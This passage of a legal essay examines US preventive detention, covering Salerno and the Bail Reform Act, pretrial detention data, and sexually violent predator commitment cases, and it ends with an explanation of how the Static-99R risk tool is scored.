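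Several of Justice Rehnquist's reasons applied only to juveniles. He wrote that children are always in somebody's custody and that the state may protect a juvenile from the consequences of his own crimes. The detention was also short, 17 days at most. But the trial court had found that nobody could reliably predict which juveniles would be violent, and Rehnquist's answer was not limited to juveniles. He wrote that "from a legal point of view there is nothing inherently unattainable" about predicting crime. He cited earlier decisions that had relied on predictions, much as the Court had done a year before in *Barefoot*, but those decisions do not show that the predictions are accurate.

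### The reasoning in *Salerno*

Congress passed the Bail Reform Act later in 1984. Its main test came after Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro were arrested in March 1986 on a 29-count indictment alleging fraud, extortion, illegal gambling and conspiracy to murder. Prosecutors said Salerno was the boss of the Mafia's Genovese crime family and Cafaro was one of its captains. At the detention hearing, they summarised wiretapped conversations and offered two witnesses who would testify that Salerno had taken part in two murder plots. Salerno challenged the witnesses' credibility and presented character witnesses and a doctor's letter. Cafaro called the recorded conversations "tough talk".

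The judge detained both men. He reasoned that the Genovese family's leaders would carry on its business while on bail, and that this business included beatings and murder. An appeals court reversed his decision. It accepted that judges could hold defendants who might flee or threaten witnesses, but thought that due process forbade jailing people simply to prevent future crimes.

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Bail Reform Act of 1984 by six votes to three. Rehnquist, by then Chief Justice, first asked whether the detention was punishment, applying the test he had used in *Bell v. Wolfish*. He found that Congress meant to prevent crimes by people on bail, a legitimate purpose, and not to punish them. He did not think detention was excessive for that purpose, because the Act covered only serious charges, another statute limited the wait for trial, and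 jailers had to keep detainees apart from convicts where practicable. He therefore classed the detention as regulation.

The defendants also argued that due process put up a "wall" against detention before a guilty verdict, and that no government interest could surmount it. Rehnquist conceded a general rule of this kind but listed exceptions. The government could hold enemy aliens in wartime, and a governor had once jailed a man without probable cause during an insurrection. It could detain non-citizens it considered dangerous while it tried to deport them. Courts had also approved detaining dangerous people who were mentally ill, dangerous defendants who were unfit for trial, and, in *Schall*, juveniles. Police could hold a suspect until a magistrate reviewed the arrest, and judges could jail a defendant who was likely to flee or threaten witnesses. Given these exceptions, he thought the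 Act was hardly novel.

The list shows that there was no absolute bar to detaining people without a conviction. It is much less help in deciding whether to add another exception, because nearly every case on it depended on something besides danger to the public, such as war, foreign nationality, illness or youth. None of these applies to a sane adult citizen in peacetime. If he is also unlikely to flee or interfere with witnesses, the only factor left besides danger is that a prosecutor has charged him with a crime.

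Rehnquist then weighed the government's interest in public safety against the defendant's interest in liberty. Congress had found that people arrested for these serious crimes were far more likely than others to be responsible for dangerous acts while awaiting trial. Rehnquist thought the government's interest was strongest when it could also prove that a particular defendant was dangerous. The defendant's interest was fundamental, but it could give way to "the greater needs of society". If the government proved that a defendant posed "an identified and articulable threat to an individual or the community", a court could stop him from carrying it out.

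Rehnquist relied heavily on the Act's safeguards:

- The government can seek detention for danger only in certain cases, including violent crimes, serious drug offences, offences punishable by death or life imprisonment, and some repeat offenders.
- It must show probable cause to believe that the defendant committed the crime charged.
- The judge must promptly hold a hearing at which each side can contest the other's case.
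- The defendant may have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine those who appear.
- The government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety.
- The judge must consider factors listed in the Act and give written findings and reasons.
- The defendant can appeal at once.
- The Speedy Trial Act limits the time before trial.

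These are stronger protections than most civil patients had before 1966. But the Act does not specify how likely the harm must be, so one judge may think a 10% chance of violence unreasonable while another would accept 30%.

The ruling was also narrower than it looks, because Salerno and Cafaro had brought a facial challenge, arguing that the Act was invalid in every case, not that the judge had misapplied it to them. The government therefore needed to show only that the procedures were adequate for detaining some defendants. Rehnquist declined in a footnote to say how long detention could last before it became punishment. He also rejected the Eighth Amendment argument, because nothing in the amendment's text limits the government to preventing flight, and he thought the remark about excessive bail in *Stack* was too weak a basis for such a rule. He concluded that detention without trial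 remained "the carefully limited exception".

### Marshall's and Stevens's objections

Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, thought the distinction between regulation and punishment worthless. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit a large share of violent crime and that much of it happens at night, then passing a law that let judges impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on anyone without a job. Under the majority's reasoning, Marshall wrote, the curfew would be mere regulation, because its purpose would be public safety, a legitimate goal, rather than punishment of the unemployed.

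Marshall's second argument concerned acquittal. Suppose a judge detains a defendant as dangerous and a jury then acquits him. The government must release him, since otherwise it could imprison people for crimes they had not committed, on less proof than a criminal conviction requires. But in law he was just as innocent before the trial as after the acquittal. Marshall saw no reason why an untested accusation should allow the state to hold him before trial if it could not hold him afterwards. In his view, the indictment had become evidence that the defendant would commit some other crime.

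Marshall also pointed out that a jury had convicted one defendant, Salerno, in a separate case, and a judge had sentenced him to 100 years in prison. The other, Cafaro, had secretly become an informant, and the government had agreed to release him on a $1 million bond that required no deposit. It had apparently stopped treating him as dangerous once he was useful. Marshall took this as proof of how much pressure the state can put on someone it can jail based on a prediction.

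Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the Act was unconstitutional but would not rule out all preventive detention. He thought the government might be allowed to briefly hold someone who was virtually certain to kill innocent people if left free, but that it should not matter whether prosecutors had charged that person with anything. He reasoned that Salerno was as dangerous before his indictment as after it, and would have remained dangerous even if acquitted.

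Rehnquist's opinion partly answers the curfew argument. The Act requires an individual finding of danger and a weighing of interests, and a curfew on everyone without a job would probably fail both tests. But Congress could limit the curfew to unemployed people whom a judge had found dangerous by clear and convincing evidence. To reject that version, the majority would have to explain why a criminal charge, but not unemployment, makes someone eligible for detention.

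Answering the acquittal argument requires the same explanation, which the majority did not give. An acquittal adds some information, but only that the jury had a reasonable doubt. The wiretaps that persuaded a judge that Salerno was dangerous would have been just as persuasive after an acquittal. A better defence of the charge requirement is that it limits the government's power. Prosecutors cannot seek to detain anyone they like, and the detention ends with the trial. This is a good practical reason for the rule. It also exposes a weakness in Stevens's position, since without a charge requirement the only safeguard would be judges' insistence on near certainty. But the need to limit the government's power does not explain why a person who has been charged has less right to liberty than his uncharged neighbour.

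### Federal detention after *Salerno*

Most federal defendants are now detained before trial. In the year to September 2025, 61.3% of defendants in non-immigration cases stayed in custody throughout, according to U.S. Courts' *Table H-14A*, up from just under 60% ten years earlier and 53% in 2006. The 2025 rate was 76.2% for all federal cases (*Table H-14*) and 53.9% when defendants in the country illegally are excluded (*Table H-14B*). These figures include people held as flight risks, so they do not show how many defendants judges considered dangerous.

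The time limits have also turned out to be weak. The Speedy Trial Act sets a 70-day limit, but many kinds of delay do not count towards it. Austin reports that the average detention had reached 255 days by 2016, and that district averages ranged from 111 to 852 days. The 1981 task force had warned that its proposal would not suit courts where defendants waited a year or two for trial. The question Rehnquist left open in his footnote therefore affects many ordinary cases.

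Rehnquist's account of the safeguards also left out the Act's presumption, for some defendants, that no conditions of release will be enough. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3142. Release or detention of a defendant pending trial*, this applies to certain people convicted of a serious offence they committed while on release in an earlier case. A second presumption depends only on the current charge, and covers most drug offences with a maximum sentence of ten years or more, along with some firearms, terrorism and child sex offences. When either presumption applies, appeals court rulings such as *United States v. Jessup* (1985) require the defendant only to produce some evidence in his favour, and the government must still persuade the judge. Austin overstates the burden when he writes that the defendant must disprove the danger by clear and convincing evidence.

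Austin estimated that the presumption for earlier violations applied to fewer than 3% of cases, while the presumption based on the charge applied to between 42% and 45%. The charge-based presumption covered 93% of drug cases. It definitely applied to only 2% of violence charges, but the records were unclear for another 44%. She also compared defendants with similar scores on the federal courts' risk scale, where category 1 is the lowest risk. The rearrest figures cover only defendants whom judges released.

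| Risk category | Released, no presumption | Released, presumption | Rearrested, no presumption | Rearrested, presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 68% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 57% | 50% | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 33% | 32% | 16.8% | 12.2% |

The presumption seems to make the most difference for the safest defendants and almost none for riskier ones. Austin concludes that the charge is a poor guide to danger. Her evidence for category 1 is weaker than it looks, because judges may have detained the most worrying people in the presumption group and released the rest. The comparison is fairer in category 4, where judges released defendants with and without the presumption at nearly the same rate, and those presumed dangerous were rearrested less often. Violent rearrests were rare in every category, involving fewer than 5% of the people released even in category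 5, the riskiest.

Law professor Alison Siegler and her students spent two years watching federal bail hearings and interviewing participants. Their report, *Freedom Denied* (2022), accuses judges of "ignoring the presumption of innocence", according to the University of Chicago's *Report reveals federal jailing crisis*. After *Bell*, the criticism would be stronger if it were that judges disregard the Act, which requires release unless the government shows good reason for detention. Siegler and her coauthors supported a 2021 bill to end the presumption of detention in drug cases in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, but the bill did not pass in that Congress.

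The right of appeal can also work against defendants. Law360's *High Court Won't Pause Mich. Activist Pretrial Jail Order* describes a man charged with threatening and cyberstalking a supporter of immigration enforcement. An appeals court ordered him back to jail to await trial, and the Supreme Court refused to halt the order.

### What jail does to the case and the defendant

Detained defendants are convicted more often and receive longer sentences than released ones, but judges also tend to detain people with worse records and stronger evidence against them. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) separated the effect of detention from these prior differences by using variation between bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County. The work rota largely determines which judge a defendant sees, so the method resembles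 that of the later Pittsburgh study of emergency doctors. As in that study, the results apply only to borderline cases.

For these people, release within three days of the bail hearing lowered the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, from an average of about 58% among detained defendants, mostly because fewer of them pleaded guilty. Release also raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by 9.4 points. But released defendants were 15.6 points more likely to miss a court date and 18.9 points more likely to be arrested again before their cases ended. After the cases ended, they were 12.1 points less likely to be arrested than if they had been detained. The researchers found no net effect on crime over two years.

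Congress was therefore right that people on bail commit crimes that detention would have prevented. But for borderline defendants, later crimes seem to offset much of this benefit, perhaps because detention can lead to a conviction and a lost job, which make it harder to live lawfully.

Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, studied 380,689 misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas. They compared defendants with the same charges, bail amounts and criminal histories. Those who stayed in jail were 25% more likely than those released to plead guilty and 43% more likely to be sentenced to jail, and their sentences were more than twice as long on average. Within eighteen months of the bail hearing, they also faced about 30% more new felony charges and 20% more new misdemeanour charges.

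Defendants who can raise bail may differ from those who can't in ways that court files do not record. To check for this, the researchers also compared defendants by the day of the week of their hearings, and found effects in the same direction. People with hearings just before the weekend paid bail more often than those with hearings a day or two earlier, probably because their relatives had more time or money. The increase in later crime may be clearer in Houston than in the other study because misdemeanour cases end quickly, which leaves little time for detention to prevent crime.

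Most of the detained people in these studies were in jail because they could not pay bail. No judge had found them dangerous after a hearing like Salerno's, so the results do not show what detention does to someone like him. But the results undermine the claim that, because the prosecution must still prove its case at trial, detention leaves the presumption of innocence intact. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, and a detained person charged with a minor offence may go home sooner by pleading guilty than by waiting to contest the charge. Detention can therefore help produce a conviction without a trial.

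### Illinois and the reaction against cashless bail

In September 2023 Illinois became the first state to abolish cash bail completely. Its Pretrial Fairness Act presumes that every defendant is eligible for release, and lets judges detain people only if prosecutors request it and the charge is one the act lists. To have someone detained as dangerous, prosecutors must prove by clear and convincing evidence that he probably committed the offence, that specific facts show him to be a real and present threat, and that no conditions of release would be enough to contain that threat. This is a stricter version of the federal system. Judges must also detain people openly, since they can no longer do it by setting bail a defendant cannot pay.

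In 2024, researchers at Loyola University Chicago's Center for Criminal Justice reported on the law's first year. The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by about 14% in urban counties, including Chicago's Cook County, and by 25% in rural ones. Courts issued warrants for missed hearings against 15% of defendants, down from 17%. Reported crime also fell, as it did across the country. Before-and-after comparisons cannot prove that the law caused these changes, but they are good evidence against the prediction that defendants would stop coming to court once they had no money at stake.

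A single case can matter more in politics than these averages. In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged a man with setting a woman on fire on a Chicago train. He had been on electronic monitoring because a judge had refused a request to detain him on an earlier charge.

President Trump had already signed an executive order against such laws, *Taking Steps to End Cashless Bail to Protect Americans*, in August 2025. It required the Attorney General to list the states and localities that had substantially ended cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety, and federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from those places. The order could not itself change any state's bail law. It also treats money as a protection against danger, which is hard to defend because a defendant's ability to pay bail doesn't depend on whether he is dangerous.

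Some states have tightened their laws. In November 2025 Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires judges to deny bail for certain violent and sexual felonies if prosecutors prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that releasing the defendant would endanger the public. After a killing on a Charlotte train, North Carolina restricted release for defendants charged with violent crimes. As of 2026, Illinois and Texas differ on money bail and on which defendants judges must detain, but both require an individual hearing before a judge can detain someone as dangerous.

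The federal government denies that many immigrants are entitled even to a bond hearing. A 1996 law requires detention of certain non-citizens who are "seeking admission", and earlier administrations applied it mainly to people who had recently crossed the border. Since July 2025, officials have applied it to almost anyone they arrest who lacks legal status, however long that person has lived in the country (Roll Call, *Trump’s immigration detention policy to face justices*, 2026). Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian, entered in 2005, applied for asylum in 2016 and received a work permit, yet the government detained him without bond in 2025. A bond hearing would have let him argue for release, though before an immigration judge whom the Justice Department employs and can dismiss. More than 500 federal judges have ruled against the policy in some 20,000 cases (Villagran, *ICE Says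 It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, 2026), and appeals courts have ruled nine to two against it. The Supreme Court agreed on 1 October 2026 to hear da Cunha's case. It will also decide whether people detained over criminal convictions or alleged terrorist ties must get a hearing once their detention is "unreasonably prolonged" (Law360, *Justices To Review Bond For Detained Noncitizens*). *Salerno* gives the government limited support, because the deportation cases Rehnquist listed concerned people whom officials considered dangerous. *Demore v. Kim* (2003) supports the government more, since the Court there allowed mandatory detention without an individual finding of danger, but that case concerned non-citizens with criminal convictions, and the Court stressed that such detention was usually brief.

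## Commitment of sexually violent predators since 1990

A prisoner normally goes free when his sentence ends, however dangerous he seems. Since 1990, twenty American states and the federal government have made an exception for some sex offenders. Under sexually violent predator (SVP) laws, a court can send a man from prison to a secure treatment centre and keep him there until he seems safe. Defenders of these laws had to persuade judges that such men were disordered enough for civil commitment, and that the extra confinement was not a second punishment for the same crime.

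### Washington's law and the *Foucha* decision

Washington state passed the first sexually violent predator (SVP) law after an attack that officials had anticipated. In 1987 Earl Shriner finished a ten-year sentence for kidnapping and assaulting two teenage girls. He had written down plans to torture children, and the state tried to commit him before his release. The attempt failed because the ordinary commitment law required a recent dangerous act, and Shriner had been locked up for a decade. In 1989 he sexually assaulted and mutilated a seven-year-old boy in Tacoma. The boy's mother campaigned for a new law, the governor set up a task force, and the legislature adopted its proposals in 1990. Legislators explained that sex offenders in custody cannot reach potential victims and so have no chance to commit the act the older law required.

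Washington had also replaced parole with fixed sentences in the 1980s, so the state had to release prisoners when their sentences ended, even if a parole board would have considered them too dangerous to release.

Two years later a case from Louisiana put the new law in doubt. Terry Foucha was charged with aggravated burglary and illegally firing a gun, and in 1984 a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a secure hospital. In 1988 the hospital's superintendent recommended his release. A doctor testified that Foucha had recovered from a psychosis probably caused by drugs but had an antisocial personality, which the doctor considered untreatable and not a mental disease. Foucha had also been in several fights at the hospital, and the doctor would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that he was safe. Louisiana law required Foucha to prove that he was not dangerous,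 so the judge sent him back.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Foucha by five votes to four. Justice Byron White wrote that a state may hold someone acquitted as insane only while he is both ill and dangerous. He contrasted the brief, closely regulated detention in *Salerno* with Louisiana's scheme, under which the state had to prove nothing and could hold people indefinitely. He wrote that Louisiana could prosecute Foucha if he had assaulted other patients. He added that many convicts probably had the same kind of personality disorder, and that Louisiana released them when their sentences ended.

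SVP laws deal with those convicts. When Kansas copied Washington's law in 1994, its legislature declared that sexually violent predators do not have a mental disease or defect that would make ordinary commitment appropriate, and that they generally have "antisocial personality features". This description is much like the facts of Foucha. To justify holding such men, Kansas needed a further condition that courts would accept in place of mental illness, and it chose "mental abnormality".

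### The Kansas procedure and Leroy Hendricks

The constitutional argument came to a head in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). Kansas defined a sexually violent predator as someone who had been convicted of or charged with a sexually violent offence, and who had a mental abnormality or personality disorder that made him likely to commit predatory acts of sexual violence. A mental abnormality meant a condition, inborn or acquired, that affected a person's "emotional or volitional capacity" and predisposed him to such offences to a degree that made him a menace to others. (Volitional capacity is the ability to control what one does.)

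For a man in prison, the original law set out these steps:

1. The prison notified the local prosecutor 60 days before the man's expected release.
2. The prosecutor had 45 days to decide whether to ask a court to commit him.
3. If a judge found probable cause, the man went to a secure facility for a professional evaluation.
4. At a trial, the state had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he was a sexually violent predator. He could present witnesses and cross-examine the state's, and if he was poor the state paid for his lawyer and for an expert examination.
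5. If the state won, he stayed in custody until his condition had changed enough for him to be safe. The court had to review the case every year, and he could petition for release at any time.

Kansas used the criminal standard of proof, although *Addington* allowed a lower one. But the jury had to find only that future crimes were "likely".

Leroy Hendricks was the first person Kansas tried to commit. His record of sexual offences against children went back to 1955. A state psychiatric hospital discharged him in 1965 as "safe to be at large", and he soon assaulted two more children. After his parole in 1972 he abused his stepdaughter and stepson for about four years. In 1984 a court convicted him of taking indecent liberties with two 13-year-old boys, and he had served almost ten years when Kansas sought to commit him.

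Hendricks asked for a jury trial, and his own testimony helped the state. He agreed that he was a paedophile and was not cured. He said that when he got "stressed out" he could not "control the urge" to molest children, and that the only sure way to stop was to die. His own expert, a forensic psychiatrist, testified that nobody could predict a sex offender's future dangerousness with any accuracy. The jury unanimously found against him. His admissions made the case for commitment unusually strong, so his case was a poor test of how the law would work for men who denied having any disorder.

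### Why the Court upheld the law

The Kansas Supreme Court had struck the law down because a "mental abnormality" was not a mental illness. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a majority of five, replied that the term "mental illness" has no special constitutional significance. Psychiatrists disagree about what counts as a mental illness, and the Court had used various terms in earlier commitment cases. In those cases the Court had required danger plus some further factor, which limited commitment to people whose condition made them "dangerous beyond their control". Hendricks met that requirement because psychiatrists recognised paedophilia as a serious disorder and he admitted that he could not control himself. Three of the four dissenters agreed with Thomas on this point, and the fourth, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, did not join that part of the dissent.

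Hendricks also relied on the Constitution's Double Jeopardy Clause, which forbids the government to prosecute or punish a person twice for the same offence, and its Ex Post Facto Clause, which forbids increasing the penalty for a crime after someone has committed it. Kansas had passed its law ten years after Hendricks's last crimes, so he would win if commitment counted as punishment.

Thomas held that commitment under the Kansas law was not punishment. Kansas had put the law in its probate code and called it civil, and he would disregard that label only on "the clearest proof" of a punitive purpose or effect. He found no retributive purpose, because the state used a man's crimes only as evidence of his condition and future danger, and could commit people who had not been criminally responsible for what they did. He found no deterrent purpose either, because people who cannot control themselves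 are unlikely to respond to a threat of confinement. The state said it held people committed under the law in much the same conditions as other committed patients. Thomas also said the confinement was not truly indefinite, because the state had to justify it again each year beyond a reasonable doubt.

Hendricks argued that confinement with no real treatment was disguised punishment. Justice Thomas answered that a state may confine dangerous people whom nobody can treat, just as it may quarantine people with an incurable infectious disease. If Hendricks was treatable, Thomas reasoned, treatment was at least a secondary aim of the law. He excused the meagre treatment programme because Hendricks was its first patient, and noted the state's assurance that committed men were by then receiving about 31.5 hours of treatment a week.

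The argument that compares commitment to quarantine depends on the offender's lack of self-control. A sex offender endangers others only if he acts, so he resembles an infected traveller only to the extent that he cannot help acting.

### Kennedy's warning and Breyer's dissent

Justice Anthony Kennedy, who cast the fifth vote, warned that commitment might in practice last for life, since professionals would hesitate to declare a paedophile safe. He thought a life sentence might well have suited Hendricks's crimes, but that the criminal courts should then have imposed it. He did not want the state to use civil commitment to make up for a plea bargain it regretted. Kennedy wrote that the Court's precedents would not support civil commitment if it became a means of retribution or general deterrence, or if mental abnormality proved "too imprecise a category".

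Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, accepted that Kansas could confine men like Hendricks for treatment but doubted that it was trying to treat them. The state told the Court that paedophilia was treatable, but when it committed Hendricks it had not funded treatment or hired qualified staff to run the programme. The programme's director later testified that Hendricks had "wasted ten months".

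Breyer's best evidence that Kansas mainly wanted to keep sex offenders locked up was that it waited until the last weeks of a prison sentence to evaluate them, although its legislature had found that they needed very long treatment. A legislature that mainly wanted to treat them would start soon after conviction rather than wait until they were about to leave prison. The law also did not require anyone to consider a milder measure, such as a halfway house. Breyer found 17 states with comparable laws. Ten of them began treatment soon after charging the offender. Of the seven that could delay it, all but Kansas and Iowa required courts to consider less restrictive options, and Iowa's law, unlike Kansas's, did not apply to past crimes.

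Thomas had no good answer to the point about timing. But Breyer's dissent would have left most of the SVP system in place, because he objected only to applying the Kansas law to crimes committed before it passed. A state could have met his objection by applying its law only to later crimes or by providing real treatment.

### *Seling*, *Crane* and *Comstock*

The Court soon made it harder to challenge a commitment with evidence of poor treatment. Andre Young, a Washington man convicted of six rapes, argued that the conditions in his commitment centre made the state's law punitive in his case. In *Seling v. Young* (2001), the justices rejected this argument by eight votes to one. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that once a court had classed a law as civil, the classification could not vary between detainees according to how officials ran the centre. Young could still sue over his conditions,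 which had to be reasonably related to the purpose of holding him, but he could not win release by showing that the centre was in effect a prison. The decision weakened Kennedy's warning, because the way a civil programme treats the people in it is usually the clearest sign that it has become punitive.

The other unsettled point was how little self-control a man must have to be committed. Michael Crane had exposed himself to a tanning salon attendant and, half an hour later, to a video store clerk, whom he grabbed by the neck and threatened to rape. Psychologists diagnosed him with exhibitionism and antisocial personality disorder. The state's experts agreed that his condition did not make him unable to control his dangerous behaviour. A jury committed him anyway, because the judge had not asked it to decide whether he could control himself.

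In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that a state must prove "serious difficulty in controlling behavior", but not a complete lack of control. Breyer, now writing for the majority, said the proof must distinguish the offender from "the dangerous but typical recidivist". He cited an estimate that 40% to 60% of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder. If that diagnosis and a likelihood of reoffending were enough, a state could commit a large part of its prison population.

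Justice Antonin Scalia complained in dissent that the Court had upheld the same law five years earlier without requiring a separate finding about control. He also thought the requirement made no sense, because a man with "a will of steel" who believed that every woman he met was inviting his advances would be in full control of himself and very dangerous. That is a fair objection to making self-control the sole test, although such a man would be delusional and so might be committed under ordinary law. Scalia had a stronger objection, which was that he doubted a judge could explain the new standard to a jury. "Serious difficulty" has no agreed measure, and a man who often gives in to an urge may be unable to resist it or may not try.

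*Crane* also weakened an argument in *Hendricks*. Thomas had said that committed people were unlikely to be deterred because they could not adequately control themselves. But the threat of confinement might deter someone who has serious difficulty controlling himself but keeps some control, especially if he expects to be caught.

Congress created a federal commitment law in the Adam Walsh Act of 2006. It allows the government to keep a federal prisoner after his sentence ends if clear and convincing evidence shows that he has engaged in or attempted sexual violence or child molestation, and that he has a serious disorder that would give him serious difficulty refraining from such acts if released. In *United States v. Comstock* (2010), the Court held 7–2 that the Constitution gave Congress the power to pass the law. Breyer, writing for the majority, reasoned that a government that may create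 crimes and run prisons may also protect the public from the prisoners in its charge. Thomas dissented because he found that the law served no federal power listed in the Constitution. The Court left open whether the law gave prisoners due process.

### Whether the disorder explains the crimes

Critics say the reasoning behind these commitments is circular. An evaluator infers from a man's several past sexual assaults that he has a condition that predisposes him to sexual assault, then cites that condition as the reason he is likely to commit more. The diagnosis seems to add nothing to the criminal record. Yet under *Foucha* a state cannot hold a man merely because he is dangerous, and under *Crane* his abnormality must set him apart from ordinary repeat offenders. Thomas's opinion in *Hendricks* is open to this objection because it allows the state to use past crimes as evidence of both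 an abnormality and future danger.

The reply is that doctors often infer a condition from behaviour and then use it to predict more of that behaviour. They diagnose alcohol dependence largely from how a person drinks, and the diagnosis is still generally considered meaningful. It also draws on other evidence, such as cravings, failed attempts to stop and withdrawal symptoms. Breyer similarly argued that Hendricks's abnormality included a specific and unusual inability to control himself, which Hendricks described in court, as well as a long history of crime.

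Much therefore depends on whether an evaluator could have made the diagnosis without the criminal record. That seems likely for Hendricks, because he reported his own urges and the standard criteria for paedophilia cover distressing urges as well as acts. It is doubtful for Crane and for many men who have raped adults. Evaluators have often given these men a residual diagnosis for unusual sexual interests, specifying an interest in non-consent, but the American Psychiatric Association has declined to recognise this as a separate disorder. Their crimes may be most of the evidence for the disorder.

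Some evaluators have instead looked for physical evidence with penile plethysmography, which measures small changes in the circumference of a man's penis while he sees, hears or reads sexual material. The test was decisive in a South Carolina case described in Reason's *Penis measurements cannot justify a sex offender's indefinite detention* (2026). Andy Hyman had twice pleaded guilty to criminal sexual conduct with a minor. Before his second sentence ended, the chief psychologist of the state's Office of Mental Health diagnosed him with paedophilic disorder but found that he was not especially likely to reoffend and did not qualify for commitment. The prosecution then sought a second opinion, as state law allowed. The second psychologist agreed that Hyman's risk was average for sex offenders on standard tests, but she also ran the arousal test and concluded that his risk was higher.

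The jury sided with her after 22 minutes. In May 2026 the state's highest court unanimously held that such tests are generally inadmissible because examiners have no standard way of conducting them. Even a perfect test of arousal would not have justified commitment by itself, although the state's lawyer had told jurors that the result did. Both psychologists already agreed about Hyman's diagnosis, and a sexual interest in children does not show how likely a man is to act on it or how hard he finds it to stop himself.

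### Who stays and who leaves

A 2020 report by the Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, counted more than 6,000 people in SVP programmes nationwide. Minnesota confines an unusually large number for its size. Courthouse News reported about 740 men in two high-security facilities there, most but not all of whom had been convicted of sex offences.

In November 2003, Alfonso Rodriguez kidnapped and killed a student named Dru Sjodin. Minnesota had released him that spring without trying to commit him. Prison officials then began referring far more men for commitment, and the number committed nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2010. Any mistakes among the new commitments stayed hidden, unlike the mistake of releasing Rodriguez.

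Patients in Minnesota's programme filed a class action in December 2011 without a lawyer, with Kevin Karsjens as lead plaintiff. After a trial of nearly six weeks, federal judge Donovan Frank ruled in June 2015 that the commitment law was unconstitutional on its face and as the state applied it. In more than twenty years, the programme had not fully discharged anyone. Wisconsin, which began committing sex offenders at about the same time, had fully discharged more than a hundred. Holding each person in Minnesota cost about $124,000 a year, at least three times as much as prison. Frank objected that it was harder to get out of the programme than into it, and that the state did not regularly reassess whether people were still dangerous.

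On 3 January 2017 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed Frank's decision. Frank had required the state to show that its law was narrowly designed to serve a compelling need. The appeals judges asked only whether it was reasonably related to a legitimate aim, and they found a "legitimate interest" in protecting citizens from dangerous sexual predators, according to Police Magazine's *Appellate Court Affirms Constitutionality of Minnesota's Sex-Offender Program* (2017). They noted that patients could petition for release themselves. Almost any law can pass this test, and it is hard to reconcile with *Foucha*, in which White described freedom from physical restraint as a fundamental right. The judges also gave little weight to Thomas's assumption in *Hendricks* that regular review would keep commitment from outlasting its purpose. Unlike Kansas, Minnesota did not have to prove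 its case again every year.

The case continued for seven more years. Gustafson (2026), writing on behalf of the patients, recounts its history in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. Frank dismissed the patients' remaining claims in 2018. The Eighth Circuit revived three of them in 2021 because he had used the wrong legal standard, then affirmed their dismissal in 2023. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024.

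The dispute since then has been over who pays the four court-appointed experts, who charged $732,924. Frank ordered the state to pay because the patients were poor. In January 2026 the Eighth Circuit ordered the fourteen named plaintiffs to pay half. It reasoned that their lawyers had joined the state in recommending an equal split in 2013, so the men presumably had some way to pay. Gustafson, who represents them, replies that his firm or a legal charity had meant to cover their share. The men earn $10 an hour for work in the programme, and the state may keep up to half of their pay and bill them for their confinement. The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to review the order in May 2026, and Ikeda (2026), for the Minnesota Attorney General's office, waived a response in June.

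The commitment law remains in force. In April 2026 the Eighth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal of another suit by patients in the programme. Releases have become possible but remain slow. In August 2016 the programme fully discharged its first patient, Eric Terhaar, a 25-year-old who had committed all his offences as a child.

### How Static-99R scores a person

Evaluators in SVP cases usually begin with Static-99R, a risk assessment tool for men who have committed sex offences. The psychologists Karl Hanson and David Thornton published the first version in 1999, and they and two colleagues revised its treatment of age in 2012. An evaluator scores ten items, mostly from official records, and adds up the points.

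| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age at release | 1 if under 35; 0 if 35 to 39; −1 if 40 to 59; −3 if 60 or over |
| Never lived with a partner for two years | 1 |
| Non-sexual violence conviction with the latest sex offence | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for non-sexual violence | 1 |
| Earlier charges or convictions for sex offences | 0 to 3 |
| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | 1 |
| Any conviction for a sex offence without contact | 1 |
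| Any victim outside the family | 1 |
| Any victim who was a stranger | 1 |
| Any male victim | 1 |

Total scores range from −3 to 12. Researchers looked at how often men with each score were later charged with or convicted of another sex offence. In ordinary samples of sex offenders, the predicted rate within five years is about 3% for a score of 0, 8% for 3, 15% for 5 and 27% for 7.

A 45-year-old man would score 5 if he had two earlier convictions for sex offences, had never lived with a partner, and his victims included a boy he did not know. He would lose one point for his age and gain two for the convictions, one for never having lived with a partner, and three for his victims. His predicted rate would be about 15%. If he were still confined at 60, his score would fall to 3 and his predicted rate to about 8%, even if he had refused all treatment. Nothing he does in custody can lower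 the score, because the items other than age describe his past. Evaluators therefore often add judgments about treatment and current attitudes.

These rates are low compared with what some laws require. Washington defines "likely" as more probable than not, but a man's predicted five-year rate passes 50% only if he scores at least 10, and very few men do. California's courts have avoided the problem by holding that a serious and well-founded risk is enough, even if it is below 50%. Prosecution experts point out that five years is a short period, that many sex offences are never detected, and that a second set of tables, for groups that officials had identified as high-risk, gives higher rates for most scores. All three points are reasonable, but the last means that an evaluator can raise a man's predicted risk by deciding that he resembles the high-risk groups, without learning anything new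 about him.

Static-99R ranks men moderately well. If one man who reoffended and one who did not are picked at random, the first has the higher score roughly 70% of the time. Evaluators can also score the same man differently. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid more than 100 forensic experts to score the same case files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher scores. The difference was much smaller for Static-99R than for a test of psychopathy that leaves more to the scorer's judgment, which is a point in favour of simple items.

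### Men who qualified but went free

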